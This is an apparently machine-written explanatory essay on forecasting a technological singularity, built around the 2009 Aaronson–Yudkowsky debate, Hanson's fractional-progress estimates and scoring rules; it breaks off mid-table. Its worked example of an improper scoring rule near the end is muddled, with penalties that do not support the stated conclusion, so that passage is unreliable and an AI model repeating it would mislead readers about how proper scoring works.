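# Forecasting a technological singularity thousands of years ahead: what such estimates can and cannot tell us

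## The 2009 estimate of "a few thousand years" and what is in dispute

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines improve their own intelligence and change becomes far faster than ever before. Estimates of when it might begin range from a few years to several thousand. In a 2009 video conversation on Bloggingheads.tv, a site for recorded debates, Scott Aaronson said that "a few thousand years" seemed reasonable to him, an estimate he has since taken back. Aaronson was then an assistant professor of computer science at MIT. He was talking with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky replied that this was not really an estimate of time.

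### The conversation

Aaronson (2009) linked to the recording from his blog on 17 August. Volunteers later transcribed it (MIRI, *New Transcript*, 2013), so the order of the argument is easy to follow.

Yudkowsky opened by saying it was obvious that in the not-too-distant future people would build an AI smart enough to improve itself. The AI would keep improving itself, and by the time it ran out of things to improve, it would be a superintelligence, a mind far beyond any human one. He asked Aaronson whether he also found this obvious and, if not, why not.

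Aaronson objected only to the timescale implied by the phrase "not-too-distant", though he added that a large enough quantitative difference can look like a qualitative one. He said that many people hear the idea as a religious fantasy, "the rapture of the nerds", but he did not share that reaction. In the scenario, computers smarter than people build still smarter computers until they reach the physical limits of intelligence. He considered this compatible with the laws of physics as he understood them, and he could find no reason in principle why it should never happen.

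Yudkowsky estimated "one to ten decades", probably on the lower side. Aaronson began to describe a gut-level intuition, and when Yudkowsky pressed him for a number, he said "a few thousand years". Yudkowsky asked whether this meant that science still had four to six times as far to go as it had come since Galileo, and Aaronson said it did. Galileo turned his telescope on the sky in 1609, four centuries before the conversation, so four to six times that period is roughly 1,600 to 2,400 years.

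When Yudkowsky asked for his grounds, Aaronson pointed to how hard AI had proved in its first fifty years (he had argued for a distant date at greater length in an essay, *The Singularity Is Far*). He then explained that by "a few thousand years" he meant his uncertainty was "in the exponent", so the wait could be hundreds of years or tens of thousands. A little later he gave a narrower range, saying he didn't know whether to say a thousand years or ten thousand. Yudkowsky had meanwhile started to speak of "5,000 years", a figure that Aaronson neither offered nor disputed.

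Yudkowsky objected that uncertainty over the exponent, if Aaronson meant it literally, implied a further wait about as long as the wait so far, which in 2009 meant another fifty or sixty years. He found it odd to suppose that a hundred times as much work remained when humans had begun to build serious computers only about 65 years before. He also asked whether quantum computers the size of the moon, which five thousand years of progress in hardware might produce, would still fall short of a human mind. He suggested that Aaronson felt intelligence was very hard to build and had picked a length of time that sounded equally impressive.

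Aaronson answered this last point, "I think that's basically correct." He said he had given a number because he liked to play games and Yudkowsky had asked for one. He was happy to reason with explicit probabilities in a limited domain that he understood, but unwilling to apply the method to everything. Yudkowsky, who did not claim to have won the argument, said that since AI had not happened yet, its date was "very much a battle of the priors". A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before considering the particular evidence.

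Aaronson made his estimate conditional on how AI would be developed. Yudkowsky had written a fable in which nine people in a basement do some mathematics and produce a superintelligence. Aaronson said that if things went that way, he had no intuition that ruled out superintelligence within twenty years. But he presumed they would not. In his experience, most technological change is a global effort, and he expected plenty of warning as AI passed through a series of stages, including ant-level and then frog-level AI.

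The best-known retelling is Luke Muehlhauser's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), a post for MIRI that sets the two estimates side by side to show how far apart informed people were. Its quotation from Aaronson joins remarks that came some exchanges apart and stops at "a few thousand years", leaving out the concession, the basement and the remark about the exponent.

### Which singularity?

The word "singularity" is confusing because people use it in different ways. A review of mathematical models, *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011), lists at least five meanings in the literature. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the main ones into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

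Accelerating change is the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. In the strong version, growth follows smooth, usually exponential curves that a forecaster can use to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

The event horizon idea comes from Vernor Vinge, who coined the term. His *Technological Singularity* (1993) attributes the coming change to the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. The core claim is that such entities would make the future different in kind from anything people have known. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, just as nobody can know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move without playing chess as well as Deep Blue.

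The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to I. J. Good, whose 1965 paper Yudkowsky took as the starting point for his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers an average of 0.9 others, the chain dies out after about ten improvements in total. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements, and the process stops only at some outside limit. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, similarly found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in growth models. This finding doesn't establish whether real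 AI research has increasing returns.

Yudkowsky separated the schools to show that their core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like contradicts both of the other schools. The event-horizon school holds that nobody can make such a prediction, and the explosion school holds that progress by then will be faster than Moore's law predicts.

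In 2009 Yudkowsky and Aaronson were estimating when the intelligence explosion would happen. Yudkowsky's opening question describes the explosion step by step, and Aaronson's reply accepts the description. Such an event can at least be dated, because a chain reaction has a start, whereas a smoothly accelerating curve has no special year unless someone picks a threshold on it.

Human-level AI, meaning AI that can do essentially all intellectual work as well as people can, is a different event from an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser (2012) treats as separate claims that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and that vastly superhuman AI would probably follow from it. The date of the explosion is then the date of human-level AI plus a gap of unknown length. Yudkowsky and Aaronson did not consistently separate the two. Yudkowsky asked whether the computers of the far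 future would still lack "human level intelligence", while Aaronson spoke sometimes of human-level AI and sometimes of the time until superintelligence. This hardly matters for Yudkowsky, because he expected the gap to be short. Aaronson never said how long he thought it would be, and his reasons all concern the difficulty of building an intelligent machine. His figure is probably best read as the time until human-level AI, with any further time until superintelligence included.

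Later forecasters took more care to define the event they were forecasting. Muehlhauser began a study of AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making body, by defining the event in terms of what machines can do rather than how they do it.

### What a timeline forecast contains

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date of a stated event. People often report only its median, the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening. The horizon is the time between when the forecast is made and the date it refers to.

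A survey from 2011 shows how much the median leaves out. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked 35 participants at a conference on human-level machine intelligence for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that such AI would exist, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Five doubted that it would ever come. Among the other thirty, according to MIRI, the median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. The horizon of the middle date is 39 years. The step from 10% to 50% takes 22 years and the step from 50% to 90% takes a hundred, so anyone who hears only "2050" misses a long tail of later dates. (People who attend such conferences tend to be enthusiasts, so the dates say little about what AI researchers in general believed.)

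Yudkowsky's 2009 answer was a decade-scale forecast (a median 10 to 100 years away), while Aaronson's was a multi-millennium forecast (a median thousands of years away). These medians are interpretations, because neither man attached a probability to anything he said. It is natural to read "a few thousand years" as the point of even odds, but that reading leaves open how much probability Aaronson would have put on the next thirty years or the next hundred.

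### Four ways to be uninformative

People who call a forecast like Aaronson's uninformative may mean that no evidence supports the number, that the range is too wide, that nobody can check it, or that it makes no difference to any choice. These four complaints need separate tests, because a forecast can fail one and pass another. An astronomer's prediction of an eclipse five centuries from now is very precise and based on excellent evidence, but nobody alive will see whether it comes true, and it affects hardly anyone's decisions. A wild guess about tomorrow's rain has no evidence behind it, but anyone can check it the next day. All four complaints can also apply to decade-scale forecasts.

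Yudkowsky's remark about feelings is a complaint about missing evidence. A reader of Aaronson's *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the blog post that announced the conversation, put it more bluntly, writing "If you can't guess, just say you can't." One can test the complaint by asking how the forecaster arrived at the number and what discovery would have changed it. If he would have said "a few thousand years" regardless of what had happened in AI laboratories since the 1950s, a listener learns nothing about AI from the figure. Aaronson's first impulse was to ask Yudkowsky where *his* estimate came from. He dismissed the retort as too glib, but it was a fair question. Yudkowsky argued at length against thousands of years but never derived his own estimate of "one to ten decades".

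Aaronson's range is enormous in years, but "a thousand years or ten thousand" covers a factor of ten, the same as "one to ten decades". Only his looser version, from hundreds of years to tens of thousands, is clearly wider, at roughly a factor of a hundred. How much a range rules out, and with what probability, matters more than its width. Even an admission of ignorance can rule out a good deal. Muehlhauser made one in a 2013 MIRI post, where he wrote that it is unreasonable to be 70% confident that AI is less than 30 years away, and equally unreasonable to be 70% confident that it is more than 100 years away. At least 30% of the probability should therefore fall after the first 30 years, and at least 30% within the first 100. Someone with a median of three thousand years would have to put nearly a third of the probability in the first century, which is probably not what most listeners took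 Aaronson to mean.

The objection that nobody can check the forecast seems strongest against a date in the fifth millennium, but it also has some force against Yudkowsky, whose range runs until 2109. A long forecast can still be checked if it implies something about the near future, and Aaronson's did, since he expected to see ant-level and frog-level AI first. Yudkowsky said that AI had already passed the ant and was heading for the frog, and Aaronson asked, "Gosh, how do you judge such things?" A milestone is only useful here if both sides would agree that it has been reached. Vladimir Levin, one of Aaronson's readers, proposed a better one on the blog: a car that could take him downtown in rush hour, park itself, and do so reliably as an ordinary product. If that came within ten years, he wrote, the singularity might be closer than it looked. That connection is open to argument, but people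 who disagree about the singularity could still agree on whether such a car exists.

Levin also asked why anyone should debate the singularity, since it will either arrive or not. Aaronson answered that the debate matters to anyone who believes both that the singularity is near and that what people do now has a fighting chance of affecting its nature in predictable ways. Without the second belief, even a very precise date would give nobody anything to do. A forecast matters, then, if a different one would change a particular decision. For Muehlhauser, that decision was how much attention to give AI, and he thought that several decades and a few thousand years had "wildly different policy implications". He argued that people should work on making the outcome a good one if AI might take over the direction of history within decades, but could turn to other priorities if they were "pretty confident"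 that it was thousands of years away.

That argument depends on both a late date and confidence in it, and Aaronson disclaimed such confidence. He allowed that the wait might be only hundreds of years, and he would not rule out twenty years for the basement scenario.

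## How a judgement of difficulty becomes a number of years

Aaronson had given almost the same estimate a year before the conversation. In *The Singularity Is Far*, posted in September 2008, he wrote that if forced to guess, he would expect "a slog of many more centuries or millennia" before human-level AI. He was answering Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, which places the singularity around 2045. The essay lays out his reasons, only some of which concern AI.

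### Reasons to expect a long wait

Aaronson's main reason came from theoretical computer science, where people often know exactly what would count as solving a problem but have no idea how to solve it. The best-known example is P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Aaronson did not spend his life on that question, because there were still far easier open questions that somebody would probably have to answer first. He saw human-level AI in the same way. He wrote that researchers who keep meeting such problems learn to hedge when asked how long the answer will take. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, but he compared those who had tried earlier to climbers in fog, who could say nothing useful about the distance to the top.

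This is a good argument for working on the easier questions, but it doesn't support an estimate of thousands of years, because if we can't tell how much work remains, we can't tell that the goal is far away.

Aaronson also argued that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way why it was the wrong one. He applied this to uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) and to quantum computers, his own subject. He asked whether anyone before 1950 had written a forecast of the twenty-first century that did not now seem mostly quaint. One reader offered an 1889 novel by Julius Vogel, a former prime minister of New Zealand, in which women hold many of the highest offices, people travel in light aluminium aircraft, and journalists send in their copy by portable telegraph. One successful forecast from a large literature does little to weaken Aaronson's point.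 But if people abandon or replace a goal, nobody ever reaches it in its original form. His point is therefore a reason to give "never" a higher probability, and it is little help in estimating how long the wait would be otherwise.

His last reason came from his own experience of programming robots for Cornell's team in RoboCup, a robot football competition, and then starting out in machine learning at Berkeley. He thought the field was making exciting progress but had a long way to go before it repeated what evolution had done in a billion years. He saw nothing in the history of science to suggest that a field must be either failing or on course to reach its ultimate goal within our lifetimes. He was right about that, so a run of successes in AI does not prove that the field is close to its goal.

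The billion years are harder to use, because evolution has no foresight and nobody knows how to convert its time into research time. One reader of Aaronson pointed out in 2009 that flight took more than 3.5 billion years to evolve, yet jets fly faster than any animal. William Newman, commenting on the 2008 essay, also argued from biology but arrived at a date centuries earlier than Aaronson's. From a rough count of the genes that control the layout of a baby's brain, he guessed that a machine able to learn as well as a baby need be no more complicated to design than the Unix operating system. Designs of that sort had usually arrived within about ten years of affordable hardware, and he thought the hardware for AI might be affordable within the next decade, which would put AI before 2030. Newman measured the difficulty by the size of the finished design, whereas Aaronson used the time evolution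 took to find it.

The record of AI research is better evidence. Leading researchers of the 1960s thought that making a computer see was about as hard as a student's summer project. Forty years later, in a foreword that another reader quoted, the computer-vision researcher Olivier Faugeras described the task as still unsolved and apparently formidable. Aaronson told the same story in 2009. People who have underestimated a problem that badly should move their estimates later, but they can't work out from this story how much later, because a task that has overrun by forty years might need ten more or a thousand more.

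*Aaronson on Singularity* (Hanson, 2008), a blog post by the economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson, replied to the essay. Hanson agreed that hand-coded AI seemed "damn hard and far off", but he still expected machines with human abilities within about half a century, because he thought people would scan a brain in detail and run a copy of it as software. Two people can therefore agree on how difficult one route is and still disagree about the date by centuries, so a forecaster who infers a late date from difficulty has to believe that every route is difficult.

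### Dividing the distance by the speed

Hanson later proposed turning expert judgement into years by asking how much progress the field has already made, rather than relying on a gut feeling about the total. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he described returning to a conference on probability in AI in 2012, about twenty years after his own time in the field. He estimated that the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance from its abilities twenty years before to human-level abilities, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others who had been in the field for twenty years roughly agreed. He concluded that, at current rates of progress, there was probably at least a century to go, "maybe a great many centuries".

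If a subfield has covered 5% of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20 / 0.05 = 400 years at constant speed, 380 of which remain. Over the next five years, Hanson put the question to researchers he met at conferences and private events. The last column of the table shows the result of the same division for a selection of their answers.

| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Years left at constant speed |
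|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | already past human level | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | under 1% | over 1,980 |
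| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | 180 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | 180 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | over 3,980 |

The table gives Aaronson's "few thousand years" if human-level AI has to wait for its slowest subfield, and a few centuries if progress in the typical subfield is enough. The answers also disagree where they should match. Kautz credited language research with half the share that Cardie had given it three years earlier. Faltings said that constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions) had already passed human level twenty years earlier, while Rossi thought that work on constraints had come a tenth of the way. They may have been thinking of different tasks, in which case their answers don't measure progress over the same distance.

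*The AI Progress Paradox* suggests why such a distance is hard to estimate. Each time AI masters something, from recognising images to passing the bar exam, people discover more of what human-level AI would involve, so the goal recedes almost as fast as the field advances. Hanson guarded against the opposite error, overestimating progress, by asking about each field as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier, because with hindsight anyone can pick out areas where progress has been great.

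The number of years depends mostly on the assumption of constant speed. If each twenty-year period covers 50% more ground than the one before, a subfield that began with 5% has about 98 years left instead of 380. If each period instead covers 5% less ground than the last, the subfield approaches human level but never reaches it, because the shares add up to 100% only after infinitely many periods. That slowdown changes the estimate from 380 years to never, yet hardly any researcher could detect a 5% change over twenty years from memory.

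AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, tested the method on a larger sample. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) compares Hanson's fifteen or so answers with 107 from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. It assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. Counting from 2020, the median wait is 372 years for Hanson's sample and 36 years for the 2016 survey. A single answer of 5% in 2012 also gives 372 years.

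The two samples differ in experience. Hanson asked only people with twenty years in their field. The eight people in the 2016 survey with that much experience gave a median of 142 years, while those with less than ten years' experience gave 24. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, so newcomers had seen little except the fast part, or that newcomers may exaggerate, but it cannot choose between these explanations. In the 2016 survey, 67% said progress in their subfield was accelerating. Three of the four people who reported acceleration to Hanson answered in 2015 or 2016, and all three said it had begun only in the last few years.

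Extending a constant speed for centuries is also a problem because the effort behind the progress was not constant. Suppose that the computing power available to researchers grew a thousandfold in the twenty years they were judging. If the same progress needs the same growth every time, nineteen more periods need 1,000^19, or 10^57, times as much computing power, which is far beyond any physical limit. The growth will have to stop earlier, and after that the old speed is no guide to further progress. People may also misjudge exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every ten years is at only 6% of its target forty years before reaching it, and someone who reports "6%" and assumes a constant speed will expect the rest to take centuries.

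Hanson still held his view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he put AI "at least a century, perhaps multiple centuries away". He concluded from this estimate that it was too early for building up a research field around the risks to be useful.

### Other long estimates and a change of mind

Some people thought that even thousands of years was too short. A commenter using the name Job argued under the 2009 blog post that no mind, however intelligent, could deduce everything about the universe while sitting alone in a room. It would have to test its ideas in the real world, and could do so only as fast as experiments allow. This argument would lengthen the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, but it gives no reason to expect human-level AI itself to arrive late.

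In December 2023 Aaronson took back his estimate in *On being wrong about AI*, admitting that he should have considered more seriously that AI might start to change civilisation within a decade. He asked his readers whether they had seen it coming in 2010. Misha Belkin, who said he worked on the theory of machine learning, replied that he had not. He explained that the theory had suggested such progress was impossible with any method in the foreseeable future, and that finding radically new methods could have taken "100 if not 1000 years". He now thought that his field had overestimated both its understanding of learning and the complexity of the human brain. Another reader, Mark Srednicki, held to Aaronson's old position and saw no sign that even human-level AI was close.

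Belkin's account is informative because he based his long estimate on a theory, not just on a feeling that AI was hard. The theory was wrong about what existing methods could do, so the estimate lost its basis.

Aaronson changed his mind because of the performance of neural networks trained on text from the internet, though he did not claim in 2023 that superhuman AI had arrived. Their performance doesn't settle when human-level AI will arrive, but it removes much of the reason for expecting it to take millennia. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, Aaronson wrote of friends who are terrified of where AI will lead in 5, 10 or 20 years, and thought they were "probably correct to be terrified".

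### Ignorance of the method and knowledge of the distance

In a 2008 comment on *The Singularity Is Far*, Yudkowsky's main complaint was that Aaronson was confusing "ignorance of AI's key with a positive knowledge of its difficulty". People know what it takes to make a star out of hydrogen, he wrote, so they can be fairly sure that no clever shortcut exists. He argued that nobody understands AI that well, and that anyone who doesn't know how to build it will find it very hard and mistake that feeling for information about how long it will take. According to Yudkowsky, flight and atomic energy had each looked fifty years away or impossible a century before they were achieved, and still did five years before.

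Aaronson replied that he had not claimed much positive knowledge, only a guess. He also disputed the history, saying that physicists in the 1930s had quickly understood that a bomb was feasible if, as Niels Bohr put it, someone turned a whole country into a uranium-enrichment factory. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, cited a biography of the physicist Leo Szilard to argue that as late as 1939 most physicists had thought a nuclear chain reaction impossible. Aaronson said he did not know what scientists had generally believed about flight around 1898, but that people had at least taken the idea seriously enough for Lord Kelvin to scoff at it.

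On 9 October 1903, just after Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac, a *New York Times* editorial suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a machine that really flew in one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later.

The editorial shows that a problem can look hopeless to outsiders when it is nearly solved, and that a recent public failure can make it look worse. It can't show how often this happens, because people still quote it for being so wrong, while nobody quotes the editorials that correctly called some other invention distant. Its writers were also journalists with no special knowledge of aeronautics. Other famous forecasts were too optimistic, such as the one behind the summer project on computer vision. To learn whether forecasters tend to predict dates that are too late or too early, one would need a set of forecasts chosen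 without regard to their outcomes.

Aaronson thought most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky lay in the phrase "AI's key". He saw AI as a problem like cancer or climate change, with "a million little keys" that open doors on to more little keys. If AI needs a million separate advances, progress should be fairly steady, and a forecaster can learn something by counting the advances so far, which is roughly what Hanson asked people to do. If it needs one key, somebody could find it next year, and past progress hardly helps to predict when.

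By 2023 Aaronson thought that neither of them had foreseen what happened. Nobody had discovered a revolutionary key, so he had been right to doubt that anyone would. But the capabilities came from making neural networks larger, which he had not expected either. He still knew of no principle that would have let him predict it.

Ignorance weakens predictions of both early and late dates, as Yudkowsky acknowledged when he wrote that poor information gives "very poor ability to predict the timing one way or the other". Someone who knows little should spread the probability widely across early and late dates. Aaronson believed in 2009 that he was doing this. He later decided that his mistake had been to put the burden of proof only on people who predicted a dramatic change, and not on those who predicted that there wouldn't be one. He advised never using radical ignorance as an excuse for guessing,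 in practice, that everything will stay basically the same.

### Exchanging a feeling for a number

In 2009, Yudkowsky suggested that Aaronson had arrived at his number of years by turning a feeling of difficulty into a length of time. In their discussion, Yudkowsky compared this step to "making emotional change between two different currencies".

Psychologists call this operation intensity matching. People can express the strength of one thing on the scale of something unrelated. When asked how loud a sound would have to be to match the seriousness of a crime, they make murder louder than theft, and they do not find the question absurd. Daniel Kahneman described in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) how people use such matches to answer hard questions about quantities without noticing it.

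Matching a feeling of difficulty to a number of years preserves order. If someone gives fusion power fifty years and human-level AI three thousand, we can reasonably infer that they think AI is much harder, and they may have good grounds for that. But the match can't supply the unit, because a feeling of great difficulty doesn't distinguish three hundred years from three thousand. Both seem very long compared with a human life. One could test this by asking the same person, some weeks apart, how many years the job will take and how many researchers' working lives it will take. If the two answers can't both be true, at least one of them came from the feeling alone.

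Aaronson conceded this only partly. He took Yudkowsky's account as another way of describing Aaronson's own uncertainty, and added that the wait also depended on how civilisation progressed and on which basic concepts he had failed to understand. He had also begun with evidence, the slow first fifty years of AI research, which gave some support for a long wait but very little for one as long as he estimated. Yudkowsky's "one to ten decades" is open to the same suspicion, since a person who finds the prospect of AI vivid and urgent may pick a time that feels close.

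Vassar challenged the size of the number. He could think of a few goals that people had reached through centuries of work with progress in every decade, but "essentially none" reached through millennia of work with progress in every century. He also noticed a tension in the essay, since people are unlikely to pursue one goal for three thousand years if they tend to discover that distant goals were the wrong ones.

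The second point is stronger. The first is undermined by Yudkowsky's own remark in 2009 that there had never been a thousand years of science. Organised research is about four centuries old, so no research project could have taken millennia, and the lack of examples is almost no evidence about whether one could.

In reply, Aaronson restored a phrase he had cut from his draft, so the published sentence now allows for "the obvious potential for black swans along the way", meaning rare events that change the whole question. He explained that AI looked like a slog of centuries or millennia *assuming* there were none, which he called far from a safe assumption. If each year brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of a surprise that delivers human-level AI, the probability that one has happened reaches 50% after about 690 years. If the chance is one in a hundred, it takes 69 years. Aaronson could therefore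 have been right about the slog and still have expected AI within a lifetime or two. He never said how likely he thought the surprises were.

### What would have to happen in the meantime

Yudkowsky asked about quantum computers the size of the moon to raise the question of what people would be doing for five thousand years. Aaronson thought such machines could plausibly still lack human-level intelligence, although he expected engineers to focus on making components smaller. Neither believed that Moore's law would continue for that long.

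Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, looked at economic growth in this way in his essay *This Can't Go On* (2021). At 2% a year, output doubles every 35 years. Five thousand years contain about 143 doublings, so output grows by a factor of

1.02^5000 ≈ 10^43.

The world now produces goods and services worth roughly 10^14 dollars a year, and the Earth contains roughly 10^50 atoms. If the economy kept growing at its present rate, by around the year 7000 it would produce about ten million dollars' worth a year, at today's prices, for every atom in the planet. Growth at that rate must therefore end long before then, so nobody can justify a forecast that AI is five thousand years away by assuming that present trends continue. Something would have to prevent AI for that long. Research could stagnate, governments could ban it, the problem could remain unsolved however much money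 and computing power went into it, or civilisation could collapse.

In the comments on *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson predicted some stagnation, with less technological change in the twenty-first century than in the twentieth. He thought the life of an average American had changed far more between 1900 and 1950 than between 1950 and 2000. In his view, transport, construction, power generation and medicine had improved "depressingly little" since, processor cores were no longer getting faster at the old rate, and it was not clear that anyone could still put people on the moon. He thought many aspects of civilisation were close to the top of an S-shaped curve or, in the worst case, a bell curve.

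Vassar found this defensible. He disputed the comparison of the two half-centuries, because life expectancy had risen faster worldwide in the more recent one, but he agreed that the world had been putting exponentially more into science for roughly constant returns. A serious slowdown might come in 30 to 40 years, once there were no new populations left to draw into research.

But a slowdown has to be extreme to delay a singularity by thousands of years. Work that would take a century at today's pace would take two centuries at half that pace. For it to take five thousand years, the average pace would have to fall to a fiftieth of today's. An economy that merely stopped growing would not slow progress that much, because it could keep paying the same number of researchers for thousands of years. Vassar also doubted that a long, gentle slowdown was stable. He thought that if technological progress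 fell by half, society would be in danger, and progress would then slow even more.

A worldwide ban could delay AI without any decline in science or wealth. For an even chance of lasting 5,000 years, though, its risk of failing must stay below about 1.4% per century. If the risk is 5% per century, the chance of lasting that long is about 8%. Enforcement would presumably also get harder as computers became cheaper. A ban might well hold for decades, but it seems unlikely to hold for several thousand years.

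**An obstacle that resources do not remove.** This is closest to what Aaronson seems to have meant, and it is the only one of these possibilities in which the difficulty of AI itself causes the delay. AI might require a great many discoveries made in a certain order, each depending on ideas that money can't buy. Some mathematical problems have stayed open for centuries even though very able people worked on them.

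Evolution produced human brains without foresight, which is evidence against a permanent obstacle. Such an obstacle would have to stop people from understanding intelligence, from copying a brain without understanding it, and from finding a working design by trial and error, as evolution did, even with enough computing power for the search. Aaronson knew of no barrier in principle. In 2023 he reported that networks had kept becoming more capable as they grew, although no one fully understood why, and this is further evidence against such an obstacle. Many of his academic colleagues expected the improvement to level off as the supply of training text ran out, and he did not know whether they were right. Even if they were, the plateau would have to be very long to make an estimate of thousands of years plausible again.

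Aaronson wrote with the most feeling about **collapse**. Kurzweil saw steady progress with occasional setbacks, but Aaronson saw "a few fragile and improbable victories against a backdrop of malice, stupidity, and greed". He wrote that earlier civilisations had been destroyed by their own violence, but that the damage was now planetary and might leave no survivors to start again.

Aaronson found some support in the Doomsday Argument. According to this argument, if humanity had a vast future ahead, anyone alive today would be among a tiny early minority of all the people who ever live. That would be surprising, so the future is probably shorter than we hope. After reading the rebuttals and the rebuttals to those, Aaronson kept only "a certain check on futurian optimism". He imagined civilisations all over the universe growing exponentially until they used up their planets and died. Most of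 their members would then live close to the end, because that is when populations are largest.

A catastrophe delays AI only if people recover from it. Vassar thought that existing technology could cause disasters that set civilisation back to the Middle Ages, or possibly to the late Neolithic. If people then had to retrace the whole path at the original speed, they would lose about a thousand years after a return to the Middle Ages and five thousand or more after a return to the late Neolithic. A single setback to the late Neolithic would therefore produce a wait as long as the one Yudkowsky questioned, even if AI had been only thirty years away when the disaster struck. If humanity went extinct first, AI would never arrive, so a forecaster who gives extinction more than a 50% chance of coming before AI has no median date to report.

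In the essay, Aaronson doubted that the singularity would come before 2045, "or even 2300". The reasons he gave in that passage were exhausted resources, ruined oceans, a changing climate, preventable deaths and the weakness of democracy. These are reasons to think that research might stop, but they are not evidence of how much research human-level AI would take if work continued. A forecaster who worries about both would do better to estimate the wait if civilisation does not collapse, and separately the chance that it will not collapse.

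## What a median of thousands of years says about the next few decades

A forecaster whose median for the arrival of human-level AI is three thousand years away usually also implies a probability that it arrives within the next twenty years. Most people alive today can check that nearer forecast, although none of them can check the median.

### Two forecasters

Two hypothetical forecasters, A and B, have median estimates for human-level AI of 3,000 years and 50 years from now. (The figures for both are this report's own calculation.) Each uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, so the wait is as likely to be more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it.

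A's standard deviation is a factor of ten, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 300 and 30,000 years. This is close to the looser of the two ranges Aaronson gave in 2009. B's standard deviation is a factor of about 3.2, half of A's on a log scale, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 16 and 158 years. This is somewhat later than Yudkowsky's "one to ten decades". Neither Aaronson nor Yudkowsky stated such a distribution.

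A's median of 3,000 years is 150 times as long as 20 years. The base-10 logarithm of 150 is 2.18, so 20 years lies 2.18 standard deviations below the median. Since 1.5% of a bell curve lies below that point, A's probability for the next 20 years is 1.5%. For B, 20 years is 0.8 standard deviations below the median, which gives 21%. The table also includes a version of A with half the spread, close to Aaronson's narrower range of a thousand to ten thousand years.

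| | A | A with half the spread | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 3,000 years | 3,000 years | 50 years |
| Middle two-thirds | 300 to 30,000 years | 950 to 9,500 years | 16 to 158 years |
| Chance within 20 years | 1.5% | 0.0007% | 21% |
| Chance within 100 years | 7% | 0.16% | 73% |

Even with a very wide spread, A gives human-level AI only a 1.5% chance of arriving in the next twenty years. With the narrower spread, the chance falls to about 7 in a million. Someone who believed that figure should think it fair to risk $1 million to win $7 by betting that human-level AI won't arrive in that time. Few people who say "a few thousand years, maybe ten" would take that bet, so they probably don't believe what their range implies.

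A median of thousands of years is compatible with a substantial chance of a singularity in the next few decades. A forecaster could put 49% on the next twenty years and the rest after the year 7000, and still report such a median. More realistically, someone might think A is probably right but give B's view a 10% chance. That person's median is still about 2,200 years, but the chance of arrival within 20 years rises from 1.5% to 3.5%. If B's view gets a 30% chance, the 20-year figure is 7.4% and the median falls to about 830 years. To judge the near term, a reader therefore needs the forecaster's probability for the next twenty years as well as the median.

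### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, uses the two most common rules to grade forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997. The Brier score is (f − x)², where f is the probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and each halving of that probability adds one bit to the penalty.

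Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters expect the smallest penalty when they state the probability they believe. A penalty equal to the gap between f and x is not proper. B believes in a 21% chance of arrival, so answering 21% has an expected penalty of 0.21 × 0.79 + 0.79 × 0.21, or about 0.33. Answering zero has an expected penalty of 0.21. Both B and A would do better to answer zero, so their answers would no longer show that they disagree.

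Squaring the gap removes the incentive to lie. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and states f, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when f = p. The expected log score, −p log f − (1 − p) log(1 − f), is also lowest when f = p.

The rules differ in how they treat extreme confidence.

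| | A | A with half the spread | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score if AI arrives within 20 years | 6.1 bits | 17.2 bits | 2.2 bits |
| Log score after 20 quiet years | 0.02 bits | 0.00001 bits | 0.35 bits |
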